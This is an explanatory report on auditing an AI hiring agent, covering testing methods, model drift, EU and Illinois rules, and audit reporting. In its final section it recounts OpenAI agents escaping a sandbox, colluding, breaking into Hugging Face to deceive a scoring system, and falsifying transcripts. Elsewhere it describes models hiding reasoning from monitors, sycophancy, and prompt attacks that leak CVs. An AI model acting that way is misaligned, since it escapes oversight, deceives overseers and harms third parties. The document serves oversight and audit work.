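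Written reasoning is also becoming a weaker guide to behaviour in general. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight might deteriorate. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, based on AISI's tests, that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

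AISI measured how much a model can do without writing down any working. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at controlling the content of their written reasoning when researchers asked them to, although they struggled to keep this up over very long texts. Because the tests used explicit instructions, they don't show how often models control their reasoning in ordinary use.

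Ranking a CV probably takes less reasoning than a 40-minute mathematics problem. The hiring agent could therefore reach its decision without writing down the real reason, so a reasoning trace that doesn't mention a career gap isn't evidence that the agent ignored it. Pairs of CVs that differ only in the gap give better evidence, because auditors can compare the agent's decisions directly. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) still describes monitoring agents' actions and reasoning as a core approach to safety, so the traces remain worth reading.

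### Partial remedies

**Replaying real cases.** An auditor can feed past cases to a copy of the agent, which removes many signs of an artificial test. OpenAI used one such method, Deployment Simulation, to predict how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would show 20 types of undesirable behaviour after release, and registered its predictions in advance. It found that realistic context seemed to reduce test awareness significantly. But the method covers only risks common enough to appear in current use. OpenAI also notes that outside evaluators generally can't get the necessary data, because users' conversations are private.

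The hiring auditor is better placed, since the employer can give it access to past applications under the contract. Replay works well for ranking a CV, which needs only the CV, the job requirements and the stored notes. Replaying a long exchange of emails is much harder, because if the new version asks an applicant a different question, the old reply no longer fits and someone has to invent a new one.

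**Unannounced tests.** The auditor can test the whole live system, including the recruiters, by submitting invented applications through the employer's normal website. A senior manager has to know about the tests, and the auditor must withdraw each application before it takes an interview from a real person or leaves a note in the agent's memory. These precautions limit the number of tests. If fifty tests produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is still about 6%. A capable model may also detect that an applicant's employer doesn't exist.

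An auditor can check whether an agent behaves the same way in tests and in live use by applying the same measure to test cases and a random sample of live ones. Suppose the agent forwards 95% of emails about health to a recruiter in tests, but only 80% in live use. With 200 test emails and 200 live ones, that 15-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, though a three-point gap could easily be. The two sets of emails must also be similar, or the gap may reflect harder cases in one set rather than different behaviour. The auditor can't make this comparison for events that haven't yet happened in live use, which are often the most serious.

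An easier check is to run the same test cases with and without a line about what the test measures. A large difference shows that the agent's behaviour depends on such cues, so its test results should be interpreted more cautiously. A small difference is less informative, because the agent may have recognised both versions as tests.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing, each with its own shortcomings. A combination makes sense for the hiring agent too. Auditors can draw most of the cases from replay, use a few unannounced tests to check the live system, and attack the agent to look for severe failures that the other two methods would not cover.

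### Wording the conclusions

The auditor's wording should match the kind of evidence behind it. The results below are illustrative.

| Evidence | A conclusion it supports | A conclusion that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| A program matched all 27,000 delivered rejections to earlier approvals in complete records | A recruiter approved every rejection delivered last year | Recruiters reviewed every rejection properly |
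| 300 random live cases contained no failures | With 95% confidence, the failure rate in that period was below about 1% | The agent doesn't fail |
| Recruiters found six wrongful rejections in a random 600 of the 25,500 unflagged cases | The best estimate for that group is 255, with a range of roughly 90 to 550, so the audit can't settle whether the employer met its limit of 270 | The employer met its limit |
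| A CV with a career gap lost in 14 of 200 pairs and won in five | The difference exceeds the employer's threshold, but chance alone would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time, so more pairs are necessary | The agent discriminates against people with career gaps |
| All 100 attacks failed | None of these 100 attacks worked on this version | The agent is secure |
| One of 100 attacks sent CVs to an outside address | An outsider can make this version disclose applicants' data | The agent is 99% secure |
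| The agent passed 300 simulated cases, with no comparison to live use | The agent met the criterion under test conditions, and its behaviour in live use is unknown | The agent meets the criterion in live use |

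## When to repeat the audit or assessment

An audit covers only the version of the agent that the auditor tested. The employer therefore has to decide which later changes it only needs to record, which require retesting part of the agent, and which require a new audit or impact assessment.

### What changes an agent, and who can see it

| What changes | Example for the hiring agent | Who can see the change |
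|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer retrains it, or a hosting company runs a compressed copy | The developer or host, while the vendor may see only a version name |
| Instructions | The vendor tells the agent to favour recent experience | The vendor |
| Tools | A calendar service returns times in a new format | The service's owner, and others once something fails |
| Memory | Recruiters' notes accumulate | Whoever can read the stored notes, usually the vendor and the employer |
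| Retrieved data | A manager edits the job requirements | The employer |
| Users | Recruiters approve rejections faster, or applicants start writing CVs with AI | The employer, if it looks at approval times and CVs |
| Other agents | A translation agent at another company gets a new model | That company |

Nobody can see everything in the table, and the first row is particularly hard for outsiders to check. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine model developers disclose about changes after release. None gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests is the one in the developer's published safety evaluation. Five of the nine document how customers can "pin" a version by requesting a fixed version by name. Other names are aliases, which the developer can point at a newer model. DeepSeek kept the alias "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while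 making ten documented releases under it. The study covers only public information, so a vendor with a good contract may learn more.

Moving the model to a different hosting company can also be a reason to repeat the audit or assessment. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure filters content by default when it serves OpenAI's models, while OpenAI's own service does not apply that filter.

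A change to one system can also affect an agent that has not itself changed. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital where one system scores patients' surgical risk and another vendor's system uses the scores to set its alarm levels on the ward. An update makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients, but the ward system may now perform worse, because its vendor validated it on the old scores.

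### An update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company had noticed the problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

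OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the standard evaluations of a model update generally looked good, and that the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and the company released the update anyway. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

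Afterwards, OpenAI committed to treating problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to announce subtle updates as well as major ones. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates before release.

This case shows that a retest should cover the combined update rather than each change separately, and that people should read some of the results, because a fixed set of tests can miss a new kind of fault. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks.

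### How often models change

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, through which customers access hosted models. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each model the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it gave to the most likely first pieces of its reply. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the researchers looked for shifts much larger than an endpoint's usual variation.

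The study found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes occur at random at that rate, an endpoint has about a 58% chance of at least one between annual audits. The rate ranged from 2.2 a year at the hosting company Fireworks to zero for the 19 OpenAI endpoints in the study. All but three of the suspected changes affected models whose weights are public. A company that needs such a model to stay the same would therefore have to run it on its own computers.

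When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius would not give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

At GPT-4.1's prices, this monitoring costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint. But only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to hosted models, return the necessary probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's replies and reports a trial on 131 endpoints. Neither method shows whether a change affects the ranking of CVs. An alert might mean only that the host has installed new chips, so it is best used as a reason to run further tests.

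There is less evidence about changes in behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The name was an alias, so the model behind it may well have been updated between the tests.

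A reported change in a pinned model version is more worrying. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment that used a dated version of GPT-4o to evaluate agents that adapt to feedback. In May 2026, eight runs showed a strong effect, with an average score of 1.18. In June, all eight runs of the same experiment scored exactly zero. The authors consider a silent update the only plausible explanation. The difference is far too large for chance, but eight exact zeros could also come from a fault in the surrounding software. Chauvin and colleagues had found no change in that dated version between June and December 2025.

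*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports a simulation in which agents showed detectable drift after a median of 73 interactions. The hiring agent handles more applications than that on an average day, but a simulated figure could easily mislead. Nannini and colleagues nevertheless cite the paper as an empirical study.

### Substantial modification

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which is an unforeseen change that affects its compliance or intended purpose. An employer that makes such a change becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The new assessment can be smaller than the first because the Blue Guide, the Commission's guide to EU product rules, does not require repeating tests on aspects the change does not affect.

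Schnurr applies the definition to a retailer whose hiring system has passed a conformity assessment for ranking applicants to entry-level shop jobs. The HR department then starts using it to judge employees for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance data, and adds analysis of applicants' videos. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the first assessment did not anticipate it. Four smaller changes are harder to classify:

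- The retailer uses the system for all its vacancies.
- It retrains the system on the past year's applications, which slightly shifts accuracy between demographic groups.
- It lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings page.
- The vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version.

The first of these seems the most likely to count, because the original assessment named entry-level jobs and the system would now rank managers as well. Whether the other three count depends on what the vendor planned for. The European Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines on substantial modification among those the Commission intended to develop in 2026.

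### Changes approved in advance

A provider can avoid repeated assessments by describing future changes in the first one. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, one of the explanatory notes to the AI Act, applies this to systems that keep learning after sale. The resulting changes do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them beforehand and assessed them in the conformity assessment.

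The hiring agent's vendor could state that recruiters' feedback may influence rankings, as long as it changes no more than 5% of decisions on a fixed set of test applications and does not lower the rank of people with career gaps. Before selling the agent, the vendor would test it with a memory full of typical feedback. The plan would then cover ordinary feedback, but not accumulated feedback that pushed the agent past either limit.

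The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar approach for medical devices that contain AI. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks manufacturers to describe the changes they plan, how they will develop, validate and introduce them, and what effect the changes will have. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission for each.

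The main difference is who approves the plan. The FDA reviews a device maker's plan, but the vendor of a hiring agent assesses its own product and so approves its own plan. Schnurr observes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. A vendor might write that it "may replace the model with any successor". Every update would then count as foreseen, even if none had been tested. An auditor should therefore check that the plan names each type of change, the test it must pass and the result that would rule it out.

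### Can a drifting agent comply?

Nannini and colleagues argue that high-risk agents with untraceable drift can't comply, because the provider must show that its system still behaves within the limits of its conformity assessment. A provider that can't distinguish a real change from ordinary variation between runs can't show this. It therefore fails the requirements on logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and monitoring after sale.

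An agent is allowed to choose among documented tools or use what it learns during one session, if the provider anticipated and tested this. Retraining the model on data collected during use may count as a substantial modification. The hardest cases are unplanned changes in the agent's behavior, such as those caused by memory that persists between sessions. The hiring agent's memory is one of these cases unless the vendor assessed its effects in advance.

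The argument is partly wrong about timing. Nannini and colleagues call their conclusion the current legal position, but the high-risk duties for recruitment systems did not yet apply when they wrote in April 2026. Even the original start date, before the postponement, was 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

It also depends on how much tracing the Act requires. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and Article 12 requires traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. If providers had to identify the cause of every shift, hardly any agent on a hosted model could pass, since outsiders can't verify which model is running. A regulator seems more likely to accept regular tests showing that the agent's behaviour stays within its limits, even if the provider can't explain every small shift.

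Under that reading, the conclusion is sound but narrower than it first appears. Nannini and colleagues list as minimum measures regular copies of the agent's tools, memory and rules, continuous monitoring against the original results, automatic detection of drift beyond set limits, and a written procedure for deciding whether a change is substantial. A vendor could do all of this for the hiring agent. It could save the stored notes every night, then run the same test applications with January's notes and with June's, on the same model version. If decisions differ more often between the two sets of notes than between repeated runs with January's notes, the added notes are the likely cause. Systems of several agents are harder to assess, because Nannini and colleagues find almost no validated methods for evaluating them.

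EU product law treats a modification as an event, such as a software update, but recruiters' feedback changes the agent a little at a time, so even with good records, no single note counts as the modification. Nannini and colleagues call this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework. Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification, but acknowledges that this would add to providers' work.

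### Fixed intervals, triggers and monitoring

| Approach | Cost | Blind spots | Ease of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed intervals | Predictable, but each audit is expensive | Whatever changes between audits | Easy, since a vendor can hold back a risky update until the auditor has left |
| Triggers | Rises with the number of changes | Changes that nobody notices, and small ones that add up | Moderate, since a vendor can split a large update or call it maintenance |
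| Continuous monitoring | Steady, and mostly reading time | Anything without a measure, and errors that reviewers don't recognise | Harder, though a provider can learn to recognise monitoring requests |

If a developer replaces its model every two months, an annual audit tests only one of the six versions used that year. Quarterly audits would cost about four times as much and could still miss two of the six.

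Someone has to check that the vendor reported its changes and that the monitoring works, and a yearly audit is a good time to do this. But the audit comes too late for most of the people an agent has harmed, and some researchers doubt that periodic checks suit agents at all. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act assumes fairly stable risks and that intermittent oversight does not give regulators the tools to oversee agents effectively. Reed and colleagues likewise conclude that supervision after the fact becomes ineffective for managing the risks of autonomous AI.

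Abraham and Bucknall propose three types of trigger for model developers. A large change in what a model can do, or in what it refuses to do, would require a full re-evaluation. A measurable drift in its responses would require updated documentation. A change to a component, such as the instructions, filters or tools, would require disclosure within a fixed time. This would cover many changes that leave the model itself untouched. They do not specify the thresholds. They also warn that developers may optimise for the reference tests while behaviour drifts elsewhere. Changing some of the tests each time would make them harder to optimise for.

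An employer can't rely only on being told about changes. It could run its own tests to detect them, but six of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample have terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read as restricting it. The contract with the vendor should permit these tests.

### How quickly an alarm works

How quickly monitoring detects a rise in errors depends mainly on how many cases people read. The manager who approved the hiring agent accepted a wrongful rejection rate of 1%, or about 270 of the 27,000 rejections delivered each year. To detect a jump to, say, 3%, outside recruiters read a random sample of delivered rejections every week, and an alarm goes off if they find too many errors.

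If errors are independent and occur at a constant rate, the weekly count approximately follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of λ errors a week, the probability of at least c errors is

P = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(c−1)/(c−1)!),

and the average wait for an alarm is 1/P weeks.

With 100 cases a week, the expected number of errors per week (λ) is 1 at the normal rate and 3 after the jump. If five or more errors in a week trigger an alarm, the weekly probability of an alarm (P) is 0.0037 at the normal rate, so a false alarm occurs about every 273 weeks on average. After the jump, P is 0.185, and the average wait for an alarm is about five weeks.

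| Cases read each week | Alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a rise to 3% | Average time to detect a rise to 2% | Reading time each week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 errors | 273 weeks | 5.4 weeks | 19 weeks | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 400 | 11 errors | 352 weeks | 1.5 weeks | 5.4 weeks | 13 hours 20 minutes |

The agent makes about 519 rejections a week on average, so a rise in the wrongful share from 1% to 3% means about ten more wrongful rejections each week. About 56 more people would be wrongly rejected before the alarm with the smaller sample, and about 16 with the larger one. With only a yearly audit, the audit would come 26 weeks after the rise on average, and about 270 more people would have been wrongly rejected by then. The larger sample takes another ten hours of reading every week, even if the rate never rises.

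A running total makes better use of the smaller sample. Each week, the employer adds that week's errors to the total and subtracts two, but never lets the total fall below zero. An alarm set to go off when the total reaches four detects the rise to 3% in about 4.4 weeks on average, with a false alarm about once every 540 weeks. This works because two slightly bad weeks in a row can set off the alarm, while the simpler rule uses only the current week's count.

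These figures also depend on the reviewers recognising every error. If they miss half the errors after the jump, the 3% rate looks like 1.5%, and the simple alarm on 100 cases takes about a year to go off. Errors may also cluster, for example when many applicants use a CV layout that the agent misreads. Clusters would cause more alarms than the formula predicts, even if the yearly rate hasn't changed. The employer would want to know about that fault anyway.

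### Freezing a version

The employer could avoid many retests by asking the vendor to pin the model version and change nothing else without permission. Audit results would then stay useful for longer, and drift would be easier to explain. If the model and instructions are fixed, a change in the rankings probably comes from the memory, the data or the people.

Pinning the model version weakens security. Chauvin and colleagues note that providers may modify a model in response to new jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around its safety rules. A pinned version may not receive those changes, so a hidden instruction that someone discovers after the audit could keep working for months. The employer's limits on outgoing email are outside the model, so they would still stop the agent from sending CVs to a stranger, but the instruction could influence a ranking.

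Freezing a model is also temporary, because developers retire old ones. Abraham and Bucknall report that Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. Two employers using the same model could therefore have had deadlines for replacing it 143 days apart.

A reasonable compromise is to pin each version for up to three months while the vendor tests its successor. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends that deployers write rules for how a model may behave and automatically block any update that breaks a rule until a person has reviewed it. Urgent security fixes should be exempt, since waiting for a test could leave applicants' data exposed. The vendor should also keep the previous version ready so it can reverse a bad update as quickly as OpenAI did.

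### A schedule for the hiring agent

The employer can decide on its response to each change before the agent goes into use. The limits and periods below are illustrative.

| Change or event | Response |
|---|---|
| A recruiter adds job-related feedback | Note |
| The vendor corrects a spelling mistake in an email template | Note |
| A new model version in the same family, new instructions or a new hosting company | Partial retest before use |
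| An urgent security fix | Immediate use, with a partial retest within five working days |
| A detection test suggests an unannounced model change | Partial retest |
| A month has passed since the last partial retest | Partial retest with the current memory |
| A model from another family, or a rebuilt memory | New audit before use |
| A failed retest, or an alarm that a second sample confirms | New audit of the affected criteria |
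| A serious incident | New audit of the affected criteria, after the investigation |
| A year has passed since the last full audit | New audit |
| A new tool, a new source of data or a higher autonomy limit | New impact assessment of the affected parts before the change, then an audit of any new conditions |
| Use for promotions, in another country or for a very different kind of job | New impact assessment, then a new audit |

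A note records what changed, when, and who approved it. The response can escalate when small changes add up. For example, each of a thousand pieces of feedback needs only a note, but if together they shift the rankings, the monthly retest should detect the shift.

A partial retest could use 200 applications that stay the same each time and 50 new ones. *RADE* (2026) recommends this combination of fixed and fresh cases, and measures drift between two versions as the share of requests whose outcome changes:

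D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)],

where g is the outcome that each version gives for request x. The employer also needs to know how often one version disagrees with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites figures of 2.8% and 7.0% for two OpenAI models in 2023.

Suppose the old version is run twice on the fixed set of 200 applications and its decisions differ on six, while the new version's decisions differ from the old version's on 20. The update has probably changed how the agent decides, and recruiters can read all 20 applications in 40 minutes. If they find 12 improvements and eight new mistakes, the agent's success rate has risen by two percentage points, but the employer should still reject the update if all eight mistakes concern people with career gaps.

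A decision can also stay the same while its content changes. An applicant might still get a rejection, but with someone else's name in it. *RADE* therefore recommends checking whether answers are correct as well as counting changed outcomes. The hiring agent's retest should also repeat the paired CVs and the security attacks, because a new model version could respond differently to either.

The employer should compare each new version with both the previous version and the one the auditor last examined. If six updates in a year each change 3% of decisions, each would stay under a 5% limit, but together they could change up to 18%.

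## Reporting findings and acting on them

Every audit of the hiring agent ends in a report. People may read it after the agent has changed, so it has to identify exactly what the auditor examined. The employer then has to decide what to do about anything that failed.

### What the report must contain

The entries below are invented for an audit of the hiring agent.

| Part of the report | Entry |
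|---|---|
| System version | Agent 4.2 until 9 September and 4.3 afterwards, with the model and instruction versions for each |
| Period | 1 January to 31 December 2028 |
| Criteria | The 13 lines of the employer's scorecard, fixed before testing |
| Access obtained | Action log, stored notes, permissions and the recruiters' queue, plus the vendor's instructions on the vendor's own computer, but nothing from the model developer |
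| Evidence | Approval records for 27,000 rejections, 60 planted errors, 100 attacks and a random sample of 600 unflagged applications |
| Findings by severity | Severe: none. Serious: recruiters caught only 30 of the 60 planted errors. Minor: the vendor announced one change four days late |
| Limits | The sample is too small to show whether wrongful rejections stayed below 270 |
| Conclusion | Qualified |

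The Illinois audit law for model developers adds requirements that help readers judge the auditor. The report must name the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe their method and the kinds of information they reviewed. The lead auditor must sign it. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that requiring a signature improves results.

The European Commission (2024) has written more detailed rules for audits under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The auditor must attach its contract with the company, justify its sample sizes, describe any change of method during the audit and record temporary failures. If the hiring agent sent rejections without approval for two weeks in May, that belongs in the report even if the vendor fixed the fault in June.

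The limitations an auditor reports should include any influence the audited company had over the text. In its review of the method behind an OpenAI safety experiment, METR (2025) disclosed that it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its post to OpenAI for approval.

### Clean, qualified and adverse conclusions

Financial auditors choose among four kinds of conclusion, which also suit an agent.

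| Conclusion | When it applies | Sentence for the hiring agent |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The evidence supports every criterion | "The employer met all 13 criteria in 2028." |
| Qualified | There are exceptions, but they don't undermine the rest | "The employer met the criteria in 2028, except that recruiters caught only half of the planted errors and we could not determine whether wrongful rejections stayed below 270." |
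| Adverse | The failures are severe or widespread | "The employer did not keep its conditions on use, because the agent sent 1,900 rejections without approval and emailed applicants' CVs to an outside address." |
| Refusal to conclude | Essential evidence is missing | "We cannot conclude whether the employer kept its conditions on use, because it has no action log or approval records for January to June." |

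The EU's platform rules leave less room for a qualified conclusion. The auditor rates compliance with each obligation as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and a single negative makes the overall opinion negative. A company therefore can't offset one serious failure by meeting its other obligations, but the overall opinion doesn't show whether it failed one obligation or ten.

Under the same rules, an auditor that can't reach a conclusion must explain why. The audit report that X (2024) published about its own platform omits every obligation for which the auditor had too little evidence to give any assurance. A reader who counted only the negative conclusions would miss them, so it is better to list criteria without a conclusion next to those that passed or failed.

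A company that expects an adverse conclusion might withhold records so that the auditor can't reach one. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. If the employer has the approval records but won't hand them over, the auditor should count that against it, but not if the records were lost in a fire.

### Who gets to read it

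| Option | Who can read the findings | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Everyone | Applicants, customers and other auditors can check the reasoning | Attackers learn which hidden instructions work |
| Redacted report | Everyone, except for the removed passages | Outsiders can check most of the reasoning | Readers can't tell whether a removed passage would change their view |
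| Confidential filing | A regulator | The auditor can include sensitive details | Applicants depend on the regulator to act |

A redacted report seems best for most agents. AISI describes a similar position from its Canadian counterpart, which argues for openness about an evaluation's purpose and method but would withhold details such as successful attacks on a model. The hiring auditor could publish the number of successful attacks and give their wording only to the employer and the vendor.

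Illinois also lets developers redact audit reports. Once the auditor delivers its report, the developer has 30 days to make a redacted copy and a general summary public. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general by then. The developer may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of information it removed and justify the removal, as far as those concerns allow.

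The developer must keep the full report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". The Act doesn't specify which model. If any frontier model counts, a developer that always has one deployed must keep every report indefinitely.

It is doubtful whether the state can obtain the unredacted audit report. DLA Piper finds no explicit right for any state body to see it. Cooley writes that the developer provides "the audit report" to the state, without mentioning redactions, but the bill the Illinois General Assembly passed supports DLA Piper's reading, because it lets officials request access to the report only "with redactions". Another clause exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to have some of them, but it gives officials no right to demand one. They would probably need the developer's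 consent or a court's help.

This is a serious weakness, because the attorney general, who alone can enforce the Act, may have to decide whether to sue based on a text the developer has edited. The EU's platform law handles this better because it lets a platform remove confidential information from the published version but requires it to give the complete report to the European Commission and its national regulator.

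### Responding to a bad finding

The Illinois auditor must include any recommendations for improvement, but the Act sets no deadline for acting on them. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform whose audit opinion is not "positive" has one month to adopt an implementation report that sets out its corrections or justifies not following a recommendation. The platform must publish the audit report and the implementation report within three months of completing the latter, according to EU Reporter. An employer could make the same commitments to its board.

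Suppose the hiring audit ends in the qualified conclusion above. If recruiters miss half of the agent's 810 wrongful rejections, 405 people a year lose an interview they deserved, 135 more than the responsible manager accepted. With a 60-day deadline to correct this, about 22 of those extra 135 people would still lose their interviews before the deadline. That deadline may be reasonable if the auditor repeats the test with planted errors when it expires.

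Having a second recruiter read every rejection that the first one approved would take nearly 900 hours a year. If the second recruiter also caught half of the remaining errors, about 200 would be left, but two recruiters with the same habits would probably miss many of the same errors. Giving the first recruiter enough time to read each CV might achieve more.

Narrower permissions work better for faults that depend on a particular tool. If an attack made the agent email CVs to a stranger, the employer could block attachments the same day, and the block would work even if nobody was paying attention. Blocking attachments wouldn't stop recruiters from approving bad rejections.

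None of these measures helps people the agent has already harmed. If the auditor's sample of 600 applications contains six wrongful rejections, the employer can write to those six people and offer them a new review. Finding the others would mean reading the remaining 24,900 unflagged applications, which would take about 830 hours. The employer could start with vacancies that are still open, where a correction can still lead to a job. If CVs were leaked, the GDPR would generally require the employer to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach, and to tell the people affected without undue delay if the risk to them is high.

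A penalty discourages companies from ignoring audit findings. In Illinois, a developer that fails to follow its own safety framework violates the law, and an audit report may contain the evidence, although an unfavourable audit is not itself a violation. Companies must also believe that penalties will be enforced, and enforcement of New York City's hiring law has been weak.

### When stopping the agent does harm

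The employer still has to review applications while the hiring agent is suspended, so suspension may be less safe than it looks. About 2,300 applications will arrive during a four-week suspension, and reading them will take about 77 hours. The employer can manage this only if it still has enough recruiters.

A permanent return to recruiters may not leave applicants better off either. Before deployment, the employer had two estimates of how many applicants recruiters wrongfully rejected each year without the agent, 135 and 540. The current figure is 405, so the return would prevent 270 wrongful rejections a year if the lower estimate is right and add 135 if the higher one is.

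In other settings, a sudden stop could be dangerous. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to book scans and has moved its booking clerks to other jobs. Switching the agent off would delay diagnoses, and a patient whose old appointment the agent had just cancelled might never get a new one. The hospital's impact assessment should name the people who would take over, and they should practise doing so. An organisation may also be able to stop only the faulty action. The employer could let recruiters write rejections while the agent continues to book interviews.

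### Liability and legal privilege

Companies and auditors both have reasons to avoid frank wording. Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises developers to review the role of legal privilege. Privilege generally lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of court if they were made for the purpose of legal advice.

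An employer's lawyer could commission a private trial audit and try to keep the results privileged. This would benefit applicants if the employer then corrected faults it would otherwise have been afraid to look for. But it could also produce a frank report that only the lawyers see and a milder one for everyone else. Privilege doesn't normally cover the underlying facts, so a court could still order the employer to produce the action log.

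Under the Illinois Act, an auditor's working papers are exempt from freedom of information requests if they reach the state. The Act gives private individuals no right to sue over violations, and it doesn't penalise a developer for an incorrect statement about risk that was reasonable and made in good faith. Its whistleblower rules protect certain employees of the developer, but not the staff of an outside audit firm. Brundage and colleagues propose independent mediation for disputes over access, so that a company can't use them to stall an audit.

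Two older US rules go further. The Environmental Protection Agency waives the punitive part of its fines for companies that find a violation through their own audits, report it within 21 days and correct it, normally within 60 days. Federal law also keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. The environmental rule seems a better model for AI agents used in hiring, because it rewards candour without taking evidence away from the people harmed. Without the audit, a rejected applicant may be unable to prove a pattern in the agent's decisions.

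### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

An inquiry after an incident, unlike an audit, tries to establish what happened. The best-documented recent example concerns OpenAI agents that escaped their isolated test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI didn't know its agents were responsible until about a week after the breach, by which time Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack.

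OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI defined the period, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators about the agents' instructions, reasoning and conduct. They agreed to exclude the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage and the planned repairs.

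The investigators' access improved as they worked. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps in a draft, OpenAI provided a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They also received more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged, and spoke with nine researchers. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

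They also couldn't run the model behind most of the attack to test how it would have behaved under different instructions, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists this quarantine among its corrective measures, along with delayed training runs and tighter isolation. The quarantine was sensible, but a company could instead keep an isolated copy for investigators.

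METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had communicated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so they could deceive the scoring system, although many media accounts described the break-in as an attempt to steal the test's answers. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

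Some uncertainty remains because the agents had tampered with the evidence. About 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified passages, and METR can't rule out subtler falsification that it missed. The investigators also had too much text to read themselves, so they delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The model made errors, tended to adopt the perspective of the agents it was reading about, and might have misled the investigators without their noticing.

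OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a high-level account of the scope and terms. The investigators state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Illinois should require auditors to make such a statement, because its law leaves it to the developer to describe redactions. METR also discloses that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting future investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

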